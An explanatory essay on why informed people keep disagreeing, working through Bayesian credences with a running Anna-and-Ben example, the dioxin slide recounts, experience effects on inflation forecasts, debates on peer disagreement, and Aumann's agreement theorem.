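# Why informed people go on disagreeing: different experience, poor communication, reasoning skill or motivated reasoning

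## What a disagreement is and where it can come from

Two people disagree about a claim when they hold different attitudes towards it. One may believe it while the other rejects it, or one may be nearly certain while the other has doubts. Many disagreements end as soon as the two compare what they know, but some persist through long conversations between people who both know the subject. In *Disagreement*, a collection of philosophical essays, Feldman and Warfield (2010) mention weather forecasters who differ over the weekend's weather, equally well-informed economists who differ over interest rates, and chess players of the same rank who differ over which side has the better position.

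Epistemologists (philosophers of knowledge and belief), psychologists and economists study why such disagreements last. The usual explanations are that the two people have seen different evidence, that they began from different assumptions, that one of them wanted a particular conclusion, that somebody made a mistake, or that they are using the same word for different things. People who are arguing tend to be sure which explanation applies. Little and Nunnari (2025) observe in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that in politics, both sides often end up equally confident that they are reading the information rationally and that the other side is biased.

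### Degrees of belief

Two people who both believe that the climate is warming may still differ a good deal in how sure they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) therefore extends the term "disagreement" to cover any difference in confidence. A degree of belief expressed as a probability from 0 to 1 is called a credence.

Suppose Anna and Ben have children at the same school, which has been trying out a new reading programme. Anna is 90% sure that the programme works, and Ben is 20% sure. They disagree about a fact. Whether the school should keep paying for the programme also depends on values. Ben could become as sure as Anna that it works and still vote against it because he would rather spend the money on music lessons. People can also suspend judgement in situations where they can't avoid choosing how to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes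 a doctor who cannot tell whether surgery or medication is better for a patient. She can suspend judgement about which is better, but she can't put off the choice of treatment, because continuing to deliberate is in effect deciding against surgery.

Bayes's rule is the standard account of how a credence should change when evidence arrives, and it is simplest in odds. Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so 90% is 9:1 and 20% is 1:4. The prior is the credence a person has before taking a given body of evidence into account. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is then:

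posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, Yudkowsky (2016) gives the example of a medical test. For every sick patient, four are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1:4. The test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 3:4, or a probability of about 43%, that a patient who tests positive is sick. Evidence with a ratio above 1 raises a credence, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. With several independent pieces of evidence, one multiplies the odds by each ratio in turn.

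### Evidence and reasoning

A person's credence thus depends on both their evidence and how they reason from it. The philosophers Brössel and Eder use this distinction to classify disagreements in *How to Resolve Doxastic Disagreement*. Evidential disagreement is a difference in the evidence two people rely on, and it often makes their beliefs differ. Reasoning disagreement, which they originally called "confirmational", is a difference in what two people take the same evidence to support. Two people can disagree in both ways and still happen to arrive at the same credence.

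The plainest evidential disagreement is one in which each person knows something the other does not. Eder, in *Disagreement in a Group*, borrows a case of two detectives, one holding the evidence against a suspect called Lefty and the other the evidence against a suspect called Righty. But people can also look at the same thing and come away with different evidence. The philosopher of science Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, describes a real instance. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of female rats that they had dosed with dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists later went back to the slides of the rats' livers twice, once in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and once in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. Nobody repeated the experiment. The slides were the same, and the number of rats with liver tumours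 was not:

| Daily dose (nanograms per kg) | 1978, Dow Chemical | 1980, for the EPA | 1990, for the paper industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

The 1990 team had a newer system of categories, designed to make such judgements clearer. The team's seven pathologists still could not agree on how to apply it, and settled the matter by majority vote.

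In *Disagreement*, a later overview, Brössel and Eder treat this as evidential disagreement, since the pathologists accepted different statements about the slides as their evidence. They attribute the difference to value judgements, so that someone who worries about lax regulation calls a borderline lesion cancer, and someone who worries about needless cost to industry does not. The case does not establish this. Douglas argues that values *ought* to guide borderline calls, because errors in either direction do harm, and she points out that the pathologists could recognise the slides from heavily dosed rats by the liver damage. But she does not show that values produced the gap. The new categories could account for much of the drop in 1990. At the highest dose, Dow's own toxicologists reported tumours in 68% of the rats and the EPA's reviewer reported them in 70%, a smaller difference than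 one would expect if each count had simply followed its sponsor's interest.

To illustrate reasoning disagreement, Brössel and Eder imagine pathologists who agree about every slide but disagree about whether the dioxin caused cancer. Something similar happened in the actual dispute. In all three counts of the slides, rats on the lowest dose did not differ significantly from rats given none. Some toxicologists took this as a sign that dioxin is harmless below a threshold, since nearly all the tumours at higher doses had appeared in livers the chemical had already poisoned, and poisoning usually has a threshold. Others answered that a group of 50 rats is too small to reveal a one-in-a-hundred rise in cancer, which would matter a great deal in a population of millions. Recounting the slides could not settle this disagreement. According to Douglas, countries that assumed a threshold set acceptable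 levels of dioxin about a hundred times higher than countries that did not.

Two people can have a reasoning disagreement even if neither reasons badly. For Eder, a person's way of reasoning is something like a rule that leads from any body of evidence to a credence, and it includes the person's prior, which is how plausible the claim seemed before any evidence came in. Two such rules can differ while both obey the laws of probability. In one of her examples, two friends have just heard Peter promise to come to their party, and both know that he sometimes cannot keep his promises. One is 70% confident that he will come and the other 90%, though neither has forgotten anything or miscalculated. Philosophers dispute whether evidence always supports exactly one rational attitude (uniqueness) or can allow more than one (permissivism). Many Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the laws of probability,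 and Brössel and Eder point out that on this view the two friends would count as equally competent. Reasoning skill, the ability to draw accurate conclusions from given evidence, has to be measured separately, by a track record or a test.

An epistemic peer is someone about equally well informed and equally competent on the question at hand. Feldman and Warfield describe a strict definition, in which peers share all their evidence and are exactly equal in ability, though they admit this rarely if ever happens. Under a looser definition, the two need only be equally likely to be right, so one person's better memory may make up for the other's extra hour of study. Philosophers argue over how far one must move towards the view of a peer who disagrees.

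### Five ways to reach 90% and 20%

Anna and Ben could have arrived at their credences by quite different routes.

Anna and Ben may have different evidence. Suppose both start at even odds, 1:1, that the programme works. Anna has read about a trial in other schools, with a result nine times as probable if the programme works as if it does not, so her odds become 9:1, or 90%. Ben has helped out in the classroom, and what he saw there is four times as probable if the programme does not work, a ratio of 1/4, so his odds become 1:4, or 20%. Neither has made a mistake. If they tell each other everything and the two pieces of evidence are independent, both should multiply 9 by 1/4 and arrive at odds of 9:4, or 69%. This is above 55%, the midpoint of their earlier estimates, because Anna's evidence was stronger. If Ben's classroom had been part of Anna's trial, multiplying would count the same children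 twice. Each must also accept what the other offers as evidence, and the case of the pathologists shows that this can fail.

Anna and Ben could instead have the same evidence but different priors. Suppose the school's test scores have risen a little, which is 1.5 times as probable if the programme works as if it doesn't. Anna expects most structured teaching to help, so she started with odds of 6:1 that the programme works. Ben expects most new schemes to disappoint, so he started at 1:6. Anna's odds become 6 × 1.5 = 9, and Ben's become 1/6 × 1.5 = 1/4. Anna goes from 86% to 90% and Ben from 14% to 20%, so they remain far apart. Ten independent pieces of such evidence, including this one, would bring Ben to 91% and Anna to above 99%. If their starting odds come from earlier experience with other schools, the difference in priors comes from an older difference in evidence.

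Motivated reasoning, handling evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants to reach, can produce the same numbers. Say that Ben wrote the reading programme that the new one replaced. He and Anna both start at even odds and both receive two items, a large trial with a ratio of 36 and a discouraging report from a teacher with a ratio of 1/4. Anna uses both: 36 × 1/4 = 9. Ben finds a reason to ignore the trial and is left with 1/4. The economist Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, models this by adding a term to Bayes's rule, which turns into a sum when one takes logarithms:

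log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio + φ × (pull of the motive)

The number φ measures how susceptible a person is to the motive, and it is zero for someone who follows Bayes's rule. Ben behaves as if he had received one more piece of evidence, with a ratio of 1/36, that cancels out the evidence from the trial. Motive can lead to a difference in either reasoning or evidence, so it does not fit neatly into Brössel and Eder's distinction between the two. Ben and Anna differ in their reasoning if he reads the trial and dismisses it, but in their evidence if he deliberately avoids reading it.

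Ben may have no stake and simply miscalculate. Suppose he and Anna both start at even odds and have two items of evidence, with ratios of 6 and 1.5. Anna multiplies the ratios to get 9. Ben gets the first item backwards, treating a result that is six times as probable if the programme works as six times as probable if it does not. He therefore gets 1/6 × 1.5 = 1/4. If he often makes such errors, his reasoning skill is lower than Anna's. If his errors have no consistent direction, they are noise, which is random variation in judgement.

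Finally, they may be assessing different claims. Anna may use "works" to mean that pupils read better at the end of the year, while Ben uses it to mean that they still read better when they leave school. If both are 90% sure of the first claim and 20% sure of the second, they are having a verbal dispute, because they disagree only about how to use the word.

### Telling the causes apart

Anna's odds are 36 times Ben's. If they are assessing the same claim, their credences alone don't show where that factor of 36 came from. In the examples above, different evidence multiplied Anna's odds by 9 and Ben's by 1/4, different priors started them at odds of 6 and 1/6, motive led one of them to ignore a single item worth a factor of 36, and in the case of error, Anna multiplied by 6 where Ben divided by 6. Thaler notes that a political disagreement observed at only one moment is likewise consistent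 with different starting beliefs, different sources of news or differently distorted inference. Watching people respond to new information is of limited help because, as Little and Nunnari note, someone who is confident because he wants a claim to be true responds much as someone who is confident for good reasons does.

Other observations separate the causes. The easiest test is to ask Anna and Ben to restate the claim without the word "works". If the dispute is only verbal, this ends it. If they then exchange all their evidence and the gap closes, the cause was a difference in evidence. Different priors, which each person could have reported before seeing the evidence, leave a gap after the exchange. Checking the working reveals a miscalculation, and a record of past answers reveals poor skill. Noise shows up when the same person judges the same case twice and gives different answers.

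Motive is harder to isolate, so researchers have devised special tests. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group at Yale, looks at new issues on which nobody has formed a view. If partisans assess the evidence on such an issue differently, their earlier beliefs about it cannot be the reason. Thaler sends people a message that should teach them nothing. A participant first gives an estimate that she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. She then hears that the truth is higher, or lower, from a source that either always tells the truth or always lies, and judges which kind of source it was. Given her estimate, both messages were equally likely from either source, so if she trusts the message more when it is welcome, Bayes's rule cannot explain it. Little and Nunnari vary the order in which people learn things, which should not affect a Bayesian's final beliefs. If Ben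 judges the trial more harshly when he already knows that it threatens his own programme, the order has mattered. Memory complicates this test, because people recall the first and last items on a list best, whatever they would like to believe.

One disagreement may also have several causes. Suppose Anna and Ben exchange their evidence, each gives the other's its full weight, and Anna comes down to 80% while Ben rises to 50%. Their odds are now 4:1 and 1:1, which differ by a factor of 4. The exchange has removed a factor of 9 from the original 36, and the remaining factor of 4 needs another explanation.

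## Different evidence and different life experience

The disagreement that remained after Anna and Ben exchanged their evidence may come from evidence they didn't share, because people rarely manage to tell each other everything. Suppose Anna taught small children for ten years, and Ben's brother went through three reading schemes at school and learned from none of them. Anna and Ben each draw on hundreds of half-remembered observations, too many to pass on in an evening.

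One can turn this into a general argument about lasting disagreement:

1. What a person should believe depends on all the evidence they have, which includes a lifetime of observation as well as the studies they can cite.
2. No two people have lived the same life, so no two people have exactly the same evidence.
3. Conversation transfers only part of it, because people run out of time, forget where their impressions came from, or cannot put what they know into words.
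4. Two people can therefore talk at length, reason without fault, and still be entitled to different beliefs.

If people disagree because they have different evidence and life experience, none of them need have reasoned badly or wanted a particular answer. People's lives clearly differ, and conversation is a poor way to convey those differences. It is much less clear that people are justified in keeping their different beliefs once they know how different their experience has been, or that experience affects beliefs the way evidence should.

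### Why two people seldom have the same evidence

The political philosopher John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), listed six "burdens of judgment", or reasons why even reasonable people disagree. The evidence may be complex and conflicting. People may agree on what is relevant but weigh it differently. Concepts are vague at the edges, different kinds of moral considerations support opposing sides, and no set of institutions has room for every value. The remaining burden is people's whole life experience, which Rawls thought shapes how they assess evidence and weigh values. He thought that in a modern society, with its many occupations and social groups, lives differ enough for people's judgements to diverge on most complicated questions.

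Rawls wanted to explain why free citizens will never all accept one religion or moral philosophy, and why the state should not impose one. He did not try to measure how much disagreement each burden causes. His description of the burden of experience is also consistent with two processes. Experience may give people different evidence, or it may change how they assess the same evidence, in which case sharing all their evidence would not end their disagreement.

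The philosopher King (2012), in *Disagreement: What's the Problem?*, argues that few real disputes are between epistemic peers in the strict sense, and that people rarely have good reason to think an opponent is their peer. He first considers a narrow notion of evidence, which counts only arguments that one could put to an opponent without assuming the point in dispute, and thinks that experts seldom share even this evidence. He imagines two metaphysicians who had similar training, have published on the same problem, and have discussed it at conferences and by letter. Each still knows some arguments that the other does not. To have the same evidence, they would need to read the same books and articles, attend the same conferences, and check carefully that they had understood each other.

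If evidence also includes experiences, intuitions and background beliefs, two people are even less likely to have the same evidence. Anna can describe her ten years of teaching, and Ben can take the description into account, but this does not give him all the evidence she has.

Equal ability is hard to establish too. King points out that a golfer's caddie may have a lower IQ than the golfer and still be the better judge of which way a putt will break. The relevant ability is reliability on the question at hand. A track record would be direct evidence of it, but people often lack one. Past experience also teaches people which sources to trust. In one of King's examples, Smith trusts the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid, and Jones trusts *The New York Times*. If the *Times* is more reliable, Jones would be right more often, even if both of them read both papers.

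King argues that small differences between people sometimes matter a great deal, in reply to the possible objection that he sets the bar too high. Two detectives may share every clue but one, and that clue may be the one that proves the defendant guilty.

King's argument suggests that different evidence could explain almost any disagreement between experts, but it does not show that this is the right explanation. The arguments that Mike knows and Keith doesn't may be trivial, or they may favour Keith's side. King also warns against taking comfort from the rarity of peers. If Anna knows that Ben's evidence differs from hers and cannot tell whose is better, she has a reason to doubt her belief whether or not he is her peer.

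### Evidence that people cannot put into words

Peter van Inwagen and David Lewis disagreed about free will, though they came about as close to sharing their evidence as two philosophers can. Van Inwagen is an incompatibilist, who thinks that nobody could act freely if the past and the laws of nature fixed everything that happens. Lewis was a compatibilist and thought that people could. They discussed the subject in many conversations and a long correspondence, and in *We're Right. They're Wrong* van Inwagen (2010) writes that he is certain Lewis understood every argument for incompatibilism that he himself knew. He could not believe that Lewis was irrational or lacked ability, and he was unwilling to call himself irrational. He was therefore tempted to suppose that he had some further evidence that he could not express and that Lewis lacked.

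People do seem to have such evidence in other areas. Van Inwagen sometimes knows that his wife is angry when nobody else does, and he can't explain how he knows. Mathematicians are often sure of a result before they can prove it. Van Inwagen suggests that some accident of his brain may let him see that one proposition follows from another, while Lewis, whose mind worked just as well, did not.

Van Inwagen ultimately finds this hard to believe. He disagrees with able philosophers on many questions, and he would have to suppose that he had been the lucky one every time. If a single quirk of his brain explained his luck, it would start to look like plain superiority. If a different quirk explained each case, it would be quite a coincidence that one person had them all.

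We also have reason to doubt intuitions about free will because nobody has been able to check whether theirs are right. A husband usually finds out whether his wife was angry, and mathematicians often go on to find the proof, so they can learn how far to trust a feeling they cannot explain. Anna can also check her sense that a class is learning to read, by comparing it with how the children do later.

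Feldman, in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, accepts that people may have evidence they cannot share, but denies that this entitles them to go on disagreeing. When evidence can be shared, as when one person has seen the early weather forecast and another the revised one, they may reasonably expect different weather until they talk. For evidence that cannot be shared, Feldman imagines two people looking out at a university quad. Both have good eyesight, and each knows the other to be honest. One sees the dean in the middle of the quad, and the other sees nobody there. Neither can give the other a visual experience, but once they have talked, each knows that the other has had one and has no reason to think the other's eyes are at fault. Feldman concludes that both should suspend judgement.

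His principle is that "evidence of evidence is evidence". If van Inwagen's unexplained insight counts in favour of incompatibilism, an equally good insight of Lewis's would count against it, and van Inwagen could not ignore that insight merely because someone else had it.

Suppose experienced teachers are four times as likely to feel that a programme is working when it is as when it is not. Anna's feeling then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If Ben knows this about teachers and believes that Anna has the feeling, her report has the same ratio for him, even if he does not have the feeling himself.

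Not everyone accepts that other people's impressions should count as much as one's own. Feldman quotes the philosopher Gideon Rosen, who imagines meeting people who prize cruelty. Rosen says that if cruelty still strikes him as obviously wrong after he has thought hard about their outlook, he still has a reason to believe it is wrong. Feldman thinks holding on in this way is a sign of stubbornness. But Rosen's example is harder for Feldman than the dean example, because few people would suspend judgement about cruelty after such a meeting. Feldman could say they have other reasons to think the admirers of cruelty are mistaken. His argument applies only where a person has no such reason.

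In practice people often think they have a reason to trust the other person's evidence less than their own. Ben may suspect that Anna feels as she does because she likes the programme's author, and she may suspect that his doubts are really about his brother. Each will then discount what the other reports. So evidence that people can't share can keep them disagreeing when they don't know, or don't believe, how good the other's evidence is. But it can't justify a lasting disagreement between two people who each accept that the other's private evidence is as good as their own. Economists have developed this point mathematically in agreement theorems.

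### What a social position lets people see

Some differences in experience come from people's position in society. Standpoint theorists, a group of mainly feminist philosophers and sociologists that includes Nancy Hartsock, Sandra Harding and Patricia Hill Collins, hold that this position affects what people are able to know, and that people with less power sometimes understand more. A servant, for example, has to understand her employers to keep her job, while they can get by without understanding her. In *Learning from the Outsider Within* (1986), Collins wrote about Black women who worked in white households in the United States. These women saw their employers' families up close but never belonged to them, and they could see through some of the families' beliefs about themselves. Standpoint theorists generally hold that people gain this advantage only by reflecting on their position,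 often together with others who share it.

Researchers can rarely measure how much a social role changes what people see, but economists have done so for prices. In the United States, women on average expect higher inflation than men. In *Gender roles produce divergent economic expectations*, D'Acunto, Malmendier and Weber (2021) traced this difference to grocery shopping. In June 2015 and June 2016, they surveyed households that were already scanning their purchases for the market-research company Nielsen. They compared the man and the woman at the head of each of 7,846 households in which both had answered, so differences between households could not explain the result.

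The women expected prices to rise by 5.1% over the next year and the men by 4.6%. In households where the man did no grocery shopping, the gap was almost twice as large. Where the couple divided the shopping more equally, the economists could not detect a gap. Differences in numeracy, financial literacy and attitudes to risk did not explain the pattern.

D'Acunto and colleagues also found that men and women with the same impression of current inflation made nearly the same forecast, so the difference in their forecasts came from different impressions. Women were more likely to report thinking of the prices of milk, bread and eggs, and men of the price of petrol. Grocery prices fluctuate a lot, and according to earlier research people remember the increases better than the cuts. Someone who shops every week therefore sees more price rises and thinks that prices in general are rising fast.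 The economists did not randomly assign couples to share the shopping, and couples who share it may differ in other ways. But the result fits the explanation that two people in the same house disagree because they see different prices.

This supports the claim that social roles give people different evidence, but not that one position gives a better view, at least of inflation as a whole. Actual inflation averaged 1.36% over the survey periods, so the men's forecasts were much too high and the women's were higher still. The women may well have known more about the price of eggs. Standpoint theorists claim an advantage mainly on questions about how power works, and inflation forecasts don't test that.

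The study also shows that a difference in evidence can come with an error in handling it. People who see more grocery prices have more evidence, but they make a mistake if they remember mainly the increases. A shopper who honestly reported her impressions would pass that mistake on.

### A lifetime of inflation

People of different ages have also been exposed to very different prices over their lives. Malmendier and Nagel (2012), in *Learning from Inflation Experiences*, studied this with a long-running University of Michigan survey that asks American consumers how much they expect prices to rise. They used answers from 1953 to 2009 by people aged 25 to 74 and averaged them by year of birth.

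Their model treats people as if they forecast inflation from what has happened in their own lifetimes. Each quarter, people compare actual inflation with what they had expected and adjust. Younger people adjust more, because a new quarter is a larger share of the life they have lived so far. In a simplified version, in which people keep track only of average inflation, the rule is:

change in estimate = (θ ÷ age in quarters) × surprise

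Malmendier and Nagel estimated θ at about 3. A 30-year-old has lived for 120 quarters, so their estimate of inflation moves by about 2.5% of the surprise, while a 60-year-old's moves by about 1.3%. If inflation is 6 percentage points higher than both expected, the younger person's estimate rises by about 0.15 points and the older person's by about 0.08. These small changes add up over several years of surprises. In the full model, people also estimate how long a burst of inflation tends to last, which widens the gap between young and old.

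The model fitted the survey well. In the high-inflation years of the 1970s and early 1980s, people under 40 came to expect higher inflation than people over 60, and the gap reached almost three percentage points. Young adults had known little except fast-rising prices, while older people also remembered the 1950s and 1960s, when prices rose more slowly. Over the whole period, when the model predicted a one-point gap between two people's forecasts from the inflation they had lived through, their stated expectations differed by about 0.67 points on average.

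Malmendier and Nagel compared people who answered in the same quarter, so news or expert forecasts that reached everyone equally cannot explain the difference. They also considered whether the old and the young buy different things, but allowing for the prices elderly people pay and for the price of petrol hardly changed the results.

So far, a difference in evidence could explain all of this. Most people who answer a consumer survey have probably never looked at a table of past inflation. A 25-year-old in 1980 may have lacked information that a 65-year-old had, and might have changed her forecast if someone had shown her the figures for 1955.

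That explanation is much less plausible for members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates at the US central bank, the Federal Reserve. A professional staff prepares forecasts for them, and Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2017), in *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, presume that the members also know their economic history. The economists estimated the inflation each member would forecast from his or her own lifetime experience of it, and compared these forecasts with 7,350 votes cast at 659 meetings between March 1951 and January 2014. Members dissented as "hawks", wanting tighter policy, in 265 of these votes and as "doves", wanting looser policy, in 160.

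Members at any one meeting tended to be fairly close in age, so their lifetime forecasts typically differed by only about 0.1 percentage points. A member whose forecast was 0.1 points higher was about 1.2 percentage points more likely to dissent as a hawk (the average rate was 4%) and about 0.8 points less likely to dissent as a dove (the average rate was 2.4%). These estimates control for age, sex, the member's role at the Federal Reserve and the party of the president in office when the member was first appointed.

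Members of the Federal Reserve's policy committee submit forecasts for its reports to Congress, and these differed from the staff's forecasts in the direction of the members' own experience of inflation. Malmendier and colleagues estimated that members gave a weight of about 37%, and possibly more, to the forecast implied by that experience. Unless members shaded their forecasts to suit their preferences, a greater dislike of inflation can't explain this, and experience had changed what they believed.

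The economists had to treat one member, Henry Wallich, separately because his history was so extreme. He was born in Germany in 1914 and lived as a boy through the hyperinflation of the early 1920s, when prices at one point rose by tens of thousands of per cent a month. He served as a Federal Reserve governor from 1974 to 1986 and dissented 27 times, more than anyone else in the Fed's history. Nearly all of these dissents were hawkish. This suggests that his childhood influenced his votes, but he is only one man, and there were good reasons to worry about inflation while he was governor.

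Experience also seems to have had a limited effect on the committee, since about 94% of the votes were not dissents. Members are often reluctant to dissent, so the votes probably understate how much they disagreed, but experience seems to have tilted the views of people who had a great deal in common. That tilt could still matter for policy. Malmendier and colleagues roughly estimated that if members had relied on the staff forecasts alone, they would often have set interest rates half a percentage point to a full percentage point lower in the 2000s.

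### Experience as evidence and as an influence

An experience has a likelihood ratio like any other evidence, but it can move a person's belief further than that ratio warrants because it happened to them. When Anna and Ben pooled her trial and his mornings in the classroom, both should have arrived at 69%. Suppose Anna does, but Ben remembers the classroom so vividly that he counts it as two such observations. His odds are 9 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 9/16, or 36%. They have the same evidence and are still 33 points apart, although Ben has no stake in the answer.

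The committee members seem similar to Ben. Changes in the economy may justify giving old figures less weight, but every member should then discount the same years by the same amount, because the inflation rate of 1948 is equally useful for forecasting next year's whether or not the forecaster was alive in 1948.

A better defence is that living through inflation teaches people things that aren't in the tables, such as how quickly shopkeepers and unions come to expect the next price rise. If so, members who departed from the staff forecast should have forecast more accurately than the staff. Malmendier and colleagues cite earlier work by Christina and David Romer, who found that such departures made the forecasts less accurate. The Romers studied the committee's forecasts as a group and did not isolate the part that came from experience, so their finding isn't conclusive, but it makes it harder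 to believe that experience gave the members valuable private information.

In a lecture on experience effects, Malmendier suggests that they arise because experience strengthens some connections in the brain, tuning it to the conditions a person has lived in. Reading about a hyperinflation would then affect people much less than growing up in one. This may well explain why people give so much weight to their own past, but it doesn't show that they should.

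The philosopher G. A. Cohen described a similar worry about his own education in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). As a graduate student at Oxford in the early 1960s, he came to accept the distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. W. V. Quine was attacking this distinction at Harvard, and Cohen noticed that people of his generation who had studied there mostly rejected it. He thought he would probably have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard. Yet philosophers at both universities could read the same arguments, and where Cohen studied has no bearing on whether the distinction is sound.

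Some of this may have been a difference in evidence after all. Oxford students would have heard the case for the distinction more often and from people who argued it well, and Harvard students would have heard the case against it in the same way. A student could correct for that by reading the other side carefully. If the student still holds the belief after that reading only because of where they first met the question, the university is what philosophers call an irrelevant influence.

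Philosophers disagree about how much this should worry anyone. Roger White, in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), argues that facts about a belief's origin often add little to the more familiar problem of disagreement. Cohen already knew that many able philosophers had considered the arguments and rejected the distinction. If that gives him a reason for doubt, he would have that reason even if he could never have gone to Harvard.

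Katia Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2018) gives the origins of a belief a larger role. She argues that a person who learns that an irrelevant influence shaped a belief should become less confident in it to the extent that this gives them good reason, independent of the belief, to think they are mistaken. She rejects the stricter rule that people must first show that they are reliable without relying on any of the beliefs under suspicion, because if enough of their beliefs were under suspicion, they would have nothing left to rely on.

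Vavova's principle lets us treat these cases differently. A committee member who learns of the Romers' results has a reason to distrust his departures from the staff forecast, and he can accept that reason whatever he thinks about inflation. Cohen's position is less clear, because he could tell that at least one of two excellent departments was leading most of its students to the wrong answer, but he had no track record to show which. Anna and Ben are better placed than Cohen. Anna could look up how her former pupils did and compare their results with how she had felt about each class at the time, and Ben could find out whether his brother's difficulties with reading were typical of children taught by the same schemes.

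## Why sharing opinions should remove disagreements based on different evidence

Anna cannot pass on ten years of teaching experience in an evening, but she can tell Ben how confident she is, which may be nearly as useful. When she had read about the trial and he had helped in the classroom, pooling their evidence moved her from 90% and him from 20% to 69%. Suppose they had told each other only the 90% and the 20%. If Ben knows that Anna started at even odds, he can work out from her 90% that her evidence had a likelihood ratio of 9, which is all he needs to reach 69%. Anna can do the same with his 20%, so neither has to describe their evidence, as long as hers is independent of his.

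So people can't justify a lasting disagreement just by saying that conversation transfers only part of what they know. Economists have proved versions of this even for cases where neither person knows what kind of evidence the other has or how strong it is. The proofs assume that the two people share a prior, as Anna and Ben did by starting at the same odds. Most of the debate is about whether real people share a prior, and whether they should.

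### Aumann's theorem

The game theorist Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved the basic result. It concerns two people who meet three conditions:

1. They have a common prior, which means that they would believe the same thing if they had the same information.
2. They revise their credences by Bayes's rule.
3. Their present credences in some claim are common knowledge. Both know them, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

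Under these conditions their credences must be equal, even if those credences are based on quite different information. Two people who see an event happen, and see each other watching, have common knowledge of it. Aumann thought that two people who trust each other and tell each other their credences also have common knowledge of those credences.

To follow the proof, imagine every situation that Anna and Ben have not ruled out between them as a matter of common knowledge, and call this set P. Anna has private information as well, so she can usually narrow things down further. P therefore divides into smaller sets P₁, P₂ and so on, one for each thing she might have observed. Her credence, q, is common knowledge, so it must be the same in all of these sets. If it differed in one of them, Ben could not be sure what it was, or could not be sure that she knew he was sure. For each of the smaller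 sets, then:

probability that the claim is true and Pⱼ holds = q × probability of Pⱼ

Adding these equations together gives:

probability that the claim is true and P holds = q × probability of P

Somebody who knew only that P holds would therefore have a credence of q. P also divides into sets according to what Ben might have observed, and if his credence is r, the same steps show that this person would have a credence of r. Both calculations use the same prior and the same set, so q and r are equal. Aumann called this result "mathematically trivial" given the right framework, and published it with some hesitation.

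Two people can know each other's credences and still disagree. In an example equivalent to one of Aumann's, a dealer draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Anna and Ben estimate the chance that it is 1 or 4. Both know that the dealer will tell Anna whether the card is in the pair 1 and 2 or the pair 3 and 4, and will tell Ben whether it is 4. The card is 1, so Anna hears "1 or 2" and estimates 1/2, while Ben hears "not 4" and estimates 1/3. Anna can work out Ben's estimate, and Ben can work out hers, because she would estimate 1/2 whichever pair she heard. But as far as Ben knows, the card could be 3. Anna would then have heard "3 or 4" and would not know whether he was at 1/3 or certain. Their estimates can still differ because Ben doesn't know that Anna knows his.

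### Reaching agreement one estimate at a time

If Ben now says "1/3" aloud, everyone can rule out the 4. Anna repeats "1/2", which she could not do if the card were 3, so Ben moves to 1/2 as well. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proves that two people with a common prior will eventually agree if they keep announcing their credences and revising them after each announcement, provided that each person could have observed only a finite number of things.

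Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, illustrates the process with nine equally likely states, which one can again think of as cards. Anna learns whether the card is in the group {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8, 9}. Ben learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} or {9}. They want to know the chance that it is 3 or 4, and the card is 1. In Liang's version the two speak at the same moment, but the steps are easier to follow if they take turns:

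| Speaker | Estimate | What everyone can conclude | Cards left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1/3 | She would have said 0 if she had seen {7, 8, 9} | 1 to 6 |
| Ben | 1/2 | He would have said 0 if he had seen {5, 6, 7, 8} | 1 to 4 |
| Anna | 1/3 | She would now be certain if she had seen {4, 5, 6} | 1 to 3 |
| Ben | 1/3 | Nothing new | 1 to 3 |

Anna gives the same answer twice, and the second time it changes Ben's mind. If she had seen {4, 5, 6}, she would have learned from his answer of 1/2 that the card was 4, and she would have changed her answer. She did not, so Ben can infer that she saw {1, 2, 3}. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two people can repeat different opinions for any number of rounds before they suddenly agree, so a person who repeats an opinion after hearing the other side is not necessarily being stubborn.

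People may also need several rounds because a credence doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In another of Aumann's examples, two people toss a coin and start by thinking every bias equally likely. Someone who has seen one head puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and so does someone who has seen three heads and a tail. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, each may at first give more weight to their own tosses. They have to keep exchanging revised estimates, and each revision shows a little more about how many tosses the other has seen.

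Two people can agree without having used all their evidence. Suppose Anna sees how one fair coin landed, Ben sees how another landed, and the question is whether the two match. Both say 50%, so they agree at once, but they would know the answer if they told each other what they saw. Liang gives a case with the same structure. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare. If the probabilities are picked at random, then with probability 1 a single exchange of credences leads both people to the answer they would have reached by pooling their information. The coins are an exception because they are exactly fair, so seeing only one of them doesn't change the probability of a match.

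### Predicting what the other person will say

Conversations between people with a common prior would sound strange to us. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Aaronson imagines Alice and Bob discussing whether anyone will build a useful quantum computer by 2050. Bob puts the chance at 5%, and Alice replies that it is 90%. In an ordinary conversation, she might hope that he would go up to 10% or 15% out of respect for her. If they share a prior, she should expect his new estimate to be 90% on average, though he may say 85% or 95% depending on what else he knows.

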